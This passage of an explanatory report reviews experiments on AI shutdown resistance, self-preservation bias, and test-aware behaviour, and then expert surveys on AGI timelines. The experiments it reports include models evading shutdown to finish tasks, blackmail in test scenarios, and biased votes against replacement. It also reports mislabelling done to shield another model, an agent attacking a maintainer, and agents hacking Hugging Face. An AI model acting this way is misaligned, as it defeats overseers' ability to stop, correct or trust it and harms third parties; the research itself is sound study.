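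When the instructions did not mention shutdown, Gemini complied with shutdown in 7% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown raised the rate to 84%, and an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else raised it to 100%. The rate stayed at 100% when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. Gemini also complied every time when the order to shut down came after it had handed in its answers. The clarified instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

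BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent check of both results. Given Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. It never resisted under Google DeepMind's wording. Finding no resistance in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The clarified instructions therefore removed any strong tendency to resist, but the tests could have missed a rare one.

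Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a general wish to survive. They too thought the models were mostly trying to finish the task, and the 2026 version of their paper is titled *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Some models had still resisted shutdown under Palisade's own clarified instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried that wording in their test and agreed that it worked less well than their own. An operator who thinks an instruction is clear may therefore be wrong about how a model will interpret it.

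The two groups agree on much of the cause but disagree about what follows from it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda see a risk of accidents, in which a model misjudges what people want, and little evidence that models have aims of their own. But a model that gets round a shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving like the coffee robot, which has no survival instinct either. When such a model complies with a clear instruction, it may still have a reason to stay on but give more weight to obeying. That is reassuring as long as the operator has foreseen the conflict and written the instruction, but an agent that works for weeks will meet interruptions that nobody foresaw.

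### How a test can separate the explanations

As with the system that edited its shutdown file, a researcher can separate the explanations by changing one feature of a test and keeping everything else the same:

| Change to the test | The model values survival for its own sake | The model wants to finish its task | The instructions are unclear | The model is playing a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
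| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Still resists | Complies | Complies | Depends on the story |
| The operator says shutdown takes priority | Resists unless it cares more about obeying | Resists unless it cares more about obeying | Complies | Depends on the story |
| Another system will finish the task equally well | Still resists | Complies | May still resist | Depends on the story |
| The same facts appear in a less dramatic scene | Still resists | Still resists | Still resists | Resists less |

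The first change is the best test of whether a model values survival for its own sake. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made this change, the resistance disappeared in all three models. The second change cannot distinguish a wish to survive from a wish to finish the task, because an obedient model might comply despite having either wish.

Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again. This may reflect a survival motive, but the models may also have been trying to finish their problems, which they could not do later if they never ran again. The warning also makes the scenario more dramatic, which might affect their behavior. A cleaner experiment would give the warning to a model that had already finished its work.

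Kutasov and colleagues tested the role-play explanation by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had another name, though the rate was still quite high when it was called Claude. The researchers think the model read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI usually go. Training had taught it how Claude should behave, but that training applied less strongly to a character with a different name. The new name did not change what the AI stood to lose, so a survival motive would not explain the difference.

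If a model has real tools, it can do the same harm whether or not it is role-playing, as The Next Web (2026) points out about the blackmail tests. Whether it is role-playing matters mainly for choosing a remedy and for predicting what the model will do in situations that look nothing like a story.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes how models behaved in tests after researchers trained them to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. The training examples argued against shutdown by pointing to concrete losses, such as accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 scenarios, each a conversation of up to eight turns, and a separate model scored the transcripts for self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one conversation that scored 8, the model clearly argued for its own continuation but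 did not refuse an order or deceive anyone.

A model's stated reasons may not reveal its actual goal. A model that mentions unfinished work may be trying only to finish it, or may be using it as an argument for staying on. Researchers can tell which only by changing the situation, for example by letting the model finish.

### Tests with the roles reversed

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for inconsistency rather than disobedience. They described an AI system in use and a possible replacement, gave test scores on which the replacement was slightly better on average, and asked whether to switch. Each of 23 models judged 1,000 cases twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. A model could reasonably advise against switching for a gain of one percentage point, but it should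 then give the same answer in both roles.

The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model votes both to keep the old system when it is the old system and to install the new system when it is the new one. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also vote against its own side in both roles 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that models almost never voted against themselves in both roles.

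Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. A version of Grok 4 Fast scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%. Models were most often inconsistent when the replacement was only slightly better. When playing the old system, they often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed as minor in the other role.

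A neutral version of the test asked the models to compare two systems without playing the role of either. Their votes mostly matched this neutral judgement when they played the replacement, but often differed from it when they played the old system, at least in the models with the highest rates. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resistance to being replaced.

An instruction to accept replacement cut the rate from 76.6% to 32.1% in one Qwen model, and from 33.2% to 3.2% in a version that reasons at length before it answers. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one also lowered the rates, by 8.7 and 16.5 percentage points respectively. One would expect this of an agent that cares more about its goals continuing than about a particular copy running.

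Role-playing could also explain this result. A model asked to speak for the existing system may defend it because that is its assigned role, and it may be gentler with a successor from the same model family. Its vote has no consequences for it. The models that reason at length may also have recognised the purpose of the test. Telling the Qwen model that it was in an evaluation lowered the reasoning version's rate to 19.7% and barely changed the other version's.

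Migliarini and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic by using the models' real names and published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores than its own. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect a tendency to defer, which would make it easy to switch off but a poor judge of when to upgrade. Migliarini and colleagues say they measured the models' choices, not the motives behind them.

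### Requests to stop during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models newer than those in the 2025 experiments, in more ordinary settings. They took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted a request to stop and recorded the model's response. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: two standard benchmarks and a set of real conversations with developers. With six different requests, this came to 63,000 tests across the seven models.

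When a model receives an order to stop in the middle of its work, the order may be fake, because attackers insert false instructions into the material that agents read. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a way to check a digital signature. With this check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% on the developer conversations.

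They also ran a smaller experiment with no signature and no way to check. In a further test they planted false requests in the files and data that the agents read, where the right response was to ignore them. The results on Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the most resistance, were:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without signature check | Stopped for a planted request, out of 32 |
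|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored 23% of the shutdown requests it could not check, but none of those it could. It also stopped for only one of the planted requests. The model may just have been careful about whom it obeyed, though a researcher who saw only the 23% might have reported an alarming amount of resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied much more often with requests it could not check, but it also stopped for most of the planted ones. The comparison is imperfect because removing the signature also removed the instructions that told the models how to respond to a shutdown request.

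Doubt about the sender explains only part of the resistance. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In a benchmark test, Kimi K3 confirmed a request and then asked for a delay because it had finished its fix but not submitted it. A separate model sorted the stated reasons into categories. On Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22.0% put the task first. On the other benchmark, more than half gave no reason. None of the named categories concerned the model's own survival, although between 8% and 17% of responses, depending on the collection, went into a category for other reasons.

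Some requests told the model only to stop its task, while others told it to terminate. A model that wanted to keep running should resist the second kind more. In the developer conversations, the non-compliance rate was 2.7% for a plain request to stop, nearly all of it from Qwen, and only 0.4% for a human overseer's order to terminate. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, a notice ordering the model to terminate "this instance" had the highest rate, 6.4%. Models that disobeyed such notices usually said they were putting the task first. These differences give little support to a survival motive, but six wordings are too few to rule one out.

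The developer conversations also made the test harder to recognise as a test. Two other models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for these tests, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The benchmark tests scored about 0.95 or higher.

Biyani and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect a model that manipulates its operator into never sending the request. It also tests only goals given in the prompt, and a goal acquired in training might produce more resistance. The low rates in 2026 are not directly comparable with o3's 79 in 100, because Palisade gave its models a chance to tamper with the shutdown mechanism, while Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' task commands and recorded only what the models tried to do.

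### How the blackmail rate fell

Anthropic has kept using the same blackmail scenario, which makes results easier to compare over time. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that earlier models had failed mainly because of a gap in safety training, though they also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so the model had not learned how to behave as an agent and fell back on what it had absorbed from human writing.

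The researchers first trained a model on examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a person with an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. Because those conversations were about other people's problems, this result is easier to explain if the model blackmailed because it lacked a clear idea of how it ought to act than if it had a strong wish to survive.

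A model that scores zero on a test may still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test, while Opus 4.5 had not. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour also depended partly on recognising the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed the activity inside the model that represented being in an evaluation. Opus 4.5's zero is more convincing evidence of good behaviour, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it would take harmful action in other situations.

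Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 14 models from six companies and found some that involved neither blackmail nor the model's own shutdown. One of these concerns goals. A model acting as an auditor had to label another model as compliant or non-compliant with an operator's instructions. In the set-up, developers would use the non-compliant label to train away the other model's refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no such mistakes. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that the compliant label would count against a model in training, none of the three gave a wrong label in 30 runs.

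Because the researchers changed only the consequence, the reversal is good evidence that the Claude models chose labels for their effects. They were protecting another model's willingness to refuse, and their own survival was not at stake. Bostrom's argument about goals and copies gives a reason to look for behaviour like this. But Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and tailored their scenarios to particular models, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

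### Incidents and self-replication

Incidents outside planned shutdown tests avoid some of the problems of artificial scenarios, but they rarely have a comparison condition. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. It was trying to overcome an obstacle to its task, not to prevent its own shutdown.

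In a much more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents that will break into a company to learn about a scoring system might also bypass an off switch that would prevent them from getting a good score. But neither this attack nor the matplotlib case is evidence of a motive to survive.

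Tests of self-replication measure whether a model could survive a shutdown if it tried. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that some models copied themselves to other machines when researchers asked them to, though one model refused in most of its runs at some stages. Copying on request does not show that a model wants to survive, but the skill still matters because the instrumental argument requires that a system be able to act to stay on. Chin reports that Palisade thought the models of 2025 lacked the independent planning ability to make a serious attempt at self-preservation. If that ability improves, switching off one computer may no longer be enough to stop a model that has a reason to continue.

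## What surveys say about whether and when superintelligence will be built

Tests can cover only existing AI systems, so researchers have also surveyed experts about future ones. Most of these surveys ask when AI will reach roughly the human level, and only a few also ask about superintelligence. The predicted dates differ by decades, but when a survey lets experts answer that human-level AI will never arrive, few do.

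### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups of people:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
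| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All four groups | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The survey used the less demanding of the two definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires typical human ability in most professions. Across all four groups, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of being achieved by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only seven of the 170 respondents answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being achieved.

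The combined date depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences were a fifth of those who received the questions but more than two-fifths of those who answered, and they expected HLMI earliest. If every group had replied at the same rate, the combined date would probably have been later than 2040.

Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate how likely machines were to go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10% for within two years of HLMI's arrival and 75% for within 30 years. The most-cited authors gave medians of 5% and 50%. Bostrom defines superintelligence as surpassing humans in "virtually all domains of interest", which is harder than surpassing everyone in "most professions", so these respondents would presumably have given it somewhat lower chances.

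The answers can be combined into a rough forecast. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and superintelligence has a 75% chance of following within 30 years, the chance of superintelligence by 2070 is at least 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%. It could be higher, because HLMI might arrive in 2050 and lead to superintelligence a few years later. For the most-cited authors, the same calculation gives at least 25% by 2080. Both calculations assume that the wait after HLMI does not depend on when HLMI arrives, and multiply medians that may have come from different people.

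### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of a much larger survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), its questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the rounds are easy to compare. All four used the stricter definition of HLMI, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

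| Round | Who received it | Response rate | Answers analysed | 50% year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | Authors at two AI conferences | 17% | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

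According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts sent its latest survey in December 2024 to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, removed the people it had contacted by mistake, and analysed the remaining 1,580. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

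The date predicted by the AI Impacts respondents came 27 years closer in eight years. It would have stayed about the same distance away if they had only been following the old habit of predicting AI "in 25 years or so". The largest change was between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and Sarma and colleagues, who put the 2022 date at 2060, count it as a shift of 13 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two rounds, and the sudden progress of language models seems likely to have changed many researchers' minds. But since the estimates moved 13 years in little more than one year, they could easily move that far again.

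AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, so part of that shift might come from the new respondents. Adding venues cannot explain the further fall to 2042 in the 2024 round, which used the same six.

The 50% year is the year in which the researchers' average forecast for HLMI reaches 50%, not the year by which half of them expect it. Each researcher gives several points on a curve, such as the years by which HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. If one researcher were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2030 and another were certain that it would arrive in 2110, their average would stay at 50% for eighty years, even though neither would give HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2070.

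The actual average forecast also spans a wide range of years. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110. Giving the forecast as "2047" leaves out the researchers' uncertainty, which is most of what they reported.

Forecasters who specialise in the subject can be just as unsure. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for expecting superintelligence soon, gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland gave the same probabilities for 2028 and 2165.

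The dates also depend on the definition used. In the 2024 round, researchers who considered every occupation instead of every task gave a 50% chance by 2098, so these dates need to be quoted with their definitions.

### From HLMI to superintelligence

HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, is close to superintelligence. A machine that did every task better than human workers would exceed them in almost every domain. The main open question would be whether it did so "greatly", as Bostrom's definition requires.

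AI Impacts also asked about this step, telling respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to estimate the chance that machines would then become "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median estimate in 2016 was 10% within two years of HLMI and 50% within 30 years. In 2022 the medians were 10% and 60%. A machine counted as vastly better if it was either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so some respondents may have had in mind a machine that matched people at a tiny fraction of their pay, which would not by itself be a superintelligence.

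If the 60% still held in 2024, when the 50% year for HLMI was 2042, the chance of vastly better machines by 2072 would be at least 30%. Müller and Bostrom's survey implies a similar figure for almost the same year. This agreement deserves less weight because the later survey used a much stricter definition of HLMI and had different respondents.

AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further research, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022, 54% of respondents put the chance at about even or higher.

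Many researchers took this argument seriously, but the typical researcher gave only a 10% chance to vastly better machines within two years of HLMI, and these answers are hard to reconcile. Timing may partly explain the difference, since a loop that takes five years to reach full speed might not achieve much in the first two. Some respondents may also have judged whether the argument made sense without checking it against their own forecasts.

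For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers agreed that AI systems could in principle improve themselves repeatedly, though none had yet done so. They disagreed about when this might happen, and those at universities were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

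The interviews covered 25 people, chosen because they were prominent, so these numbers do not measure how common the views are. The interviews do suggest that the experts' disagreement is about how strong the feedback loop is, which is also the main uncertainty in the economic models of AI research.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly instead of drawing a new sample each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of members of the public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events.

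In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about a demanding form of AGI, an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

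The assumption makes the forecast date earlier than it would otherwise be. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% some time after 2050, when 62.5% of the 80% chance has accumulated. This calculation is approximate because it again combines medians from two questions.

Experts also had to predict what the panel would agree on, which may differ from what will be true. Someone could expect AGI in 2045 but think that most panelists would deny it had arrived until 2055. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally misreported the result of a similar question as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The wording was later corrected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel. The average expert had predicted that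 23% of panelists would say the state of AI in 2030 most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who thought rapid progress was almost certain could have given the same answer.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that any model could do this reliably took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

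Those two expert forecasts imply that progress will slow. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The experts may have expected something to slow progress, such as a shortage of chips or money. They may also have been reluctant to extend a steep trend for more than a few months. The superforecasters, whose forecast for the end of 2026 was nearly the same, were less reluctant to extend it.

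### Present methods

Researchers are much more doubtful that present methods will produce AGI than that AGI is possible. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of whom worked at universities, for its presidential panel on the future of AI research. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

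A researcher who expects somebody to discover a better method in 2028 could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030. This result therefore doesn't show that most experts think AGI is far away, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Since 2022, developers have added long reasoning and extensive practice on programming tasks to language models, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as scaling or as a new approach.

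A more recent poll by Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 researchers about both methods and dates. It ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026 and, like a 2016 poll by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, asked about superintelligence directly. The respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, which could include preprints that had not been peer-reviewed. This is a lower bar than the one AI Impacts sets, which is a paper at a leading venue.

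Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9%, about four people, thought it could not be built. For the poll, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

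Of the respondents, 52.4% thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought that current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought that they might be. The last two groups total 45.6%, close to the 46.6% who thought AGI was already here or at most two years away. These may be largely the same people, which would mean that the disagreement about dates is mostly about whether the field needs another major discovery.

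Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence, which Cybernews defined as a system that would considerably exceed the best human experts in many intellectual fields. Of those surveyed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years, and 5.9% thought it already existed.

It is hard to believe that any system in October 2026 greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains of interest, as Bostrom's definition requires. The 5.9%, only about six people, may have been thinking of mathematics and programming, which could loosely be called "a wide range of fields". Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, the results near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a poll of people who agreed to answer online may be further off.

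The poll also asked about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. Of the respondents, 26.2% said this ability already existed, and 2.9% said it would never exist. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed a year earlier, who were better placed than most to know, thought it had not yet happened. Some of the difference may be due to real progress during that year, but some probably comes from how much human involvement respondents counted as "little".

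### Who answers

When only a tenth of researchers reply to a survey, the replies alone are weak evidence of what the rest think. If 80% of those who reply agree with a statement, the share of the whole group that agrees could be anywhere from 8%, if all the others disagree, to 98%, if they all agree. Nobody thinks the true figure is at either extreme, but narrowing the range requires some evidence that the people who didn't reply are similar to those who did.

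A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted that the respondents were representative of AI researchers. She pointed out that many researchers do not seem very worried about AI, so they might not have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently.

Grace answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would mention danger. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. A response rate of 15% is not unusual. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but large surveys generally have lower rates, with about 10% expected for those with more than 20,000 invitations. A 2025 survey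 of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

AI Impacts also looked up details about many of the people who had not replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general, but they made up only about a tenth of the survey population. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than others, so correcting for this would make the forecast slightly earlier. These checks are reassuring about the characteristics that AI Impacts could look up, but they cannot rule out that people interested enough in the future of AI to spend a quarter of an hour on the survey hold different opinions from less interested researchers of the same sex, background and employer.

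A more serious omission is that, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample contains too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Including more of them would probably have made the survey's forecast date earlier. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers were, and Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

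If company researchers gave an earlier date, it would not necessarily be more accurate. They have the advantage of having used models that nobody outside has seen. But some of them joined because they already expected AGI soon, and many own shares whose value depends on other people expecting it too. Sarma and colleagues see a milder version of this problem in the whole field, since surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can do. Students who thought human-level AI was impossible would have had one less reason to enter the field.

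In 2026 Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiments, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. The interviews cannot stand in for a survey of company staff. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade says that the twelve are not representative, because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

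### How far to trust the dates

Forecasts of HLMI are hard to check. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It did not arrive, but this hardly counts against the forecast, because an event with a 10% chance should not happen nine times out of ten.

Smaller predictions from the same surveys provide a better test. In 2016, the AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could write a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models could do this by 2023. The respondents gave the same chance that AI could drive a truck by 2027. Driverless trucks now carry freight on a few routes, but they cannot yet replace human drivers in general. The respondents seem to have underestimated progress with text and been closer to the truth, or even too optimistic, about machines that move around in the world. This matters for HLMI, which requires both abilities.

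*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI would build a payment processing site from scratch, write a song that people could not tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. AI has probably achieved the fine-tuning task ahead of 2028, since recent models can beat people at some optimisation problems in AI research. The same respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

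If experts have predicted software milestones too late, that is only weak evidence that their dates for HLMI are too late as well. A forecast of when AI will write essays can be three years off because one method worked better than expected, and that method might not help with the remaining obstacles to HLMI. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It argues that they are still worth collecting because governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

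The latest guesses are also old. The AI Impacts respondents answered in December 2024, about 21 months before publication. That was two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so they had seen none of the progress that the Epoch Capabilities Index has recorded since then. Given how far the dates moved in 2023, the same people might well give an earlier year today. Even a survey that takes only weeks can become outdated before it ends. While the Forecasting Research Institute was collecting answers in May 2026, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark that the panel was forecasting.

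The dates also assume that nobody bans or deliberately delays AI development, though many respondents might want a delay. AI Impacts, like Müller and Bostrom, asks researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34% of respondents said slower AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, the same share as preferred faster development. Playtech puts support for a slowdown in the Cybernews poll at almost 40%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. If governments or companies did either, superintelligence could arrive much later than the surveys suggest, even if every forecast were correct under that assumption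 of no major disruption.

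## What surveys say about self-preservation

Far more surveys have asked when advanced AI will arrive than how it would behave. The most direct question about self-preservation comes from a small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). It asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", and 51% agreed. Other surveys have asked experts about the instrumental argument, usually as part of a longer question.

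### Field's 111 experts

This survey was separate from the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most invitees had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but a year's experience in the field was enough to qualify. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

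Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For this survey, AGI meant an AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field then asked them to read a short text about AI and rate the statements again. Their answers before the reading were:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
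|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
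| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Even if Field had chosen the 111 experts at random, the 51% would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the share among all such experts might be anywhere from 42% to 60%. The average of 3.39 is closer to neutral than to "agree". Field lists self-preservation as both a point of consensus and a point of disagreement. "Disagreement" seems the better description, since barely half of the respondents agreed.

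Someone who thinks future AIs will be tools without goals can hardly also expect them to develop drives. At most 88% of respondents endorsed at least one of these views, so at least 12% endorsed neither. But someone can consistently expect an AI to resist shutdown and also think that people could always turn it off, as long as they expect the resistance to fail.

The three professional groups gave similar answers about whether an advanced AI would have a drive for self-preservation. Safety researchers averaged only 0.36 points higher than academics on this question, but the two groups were 1.64 points apart on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

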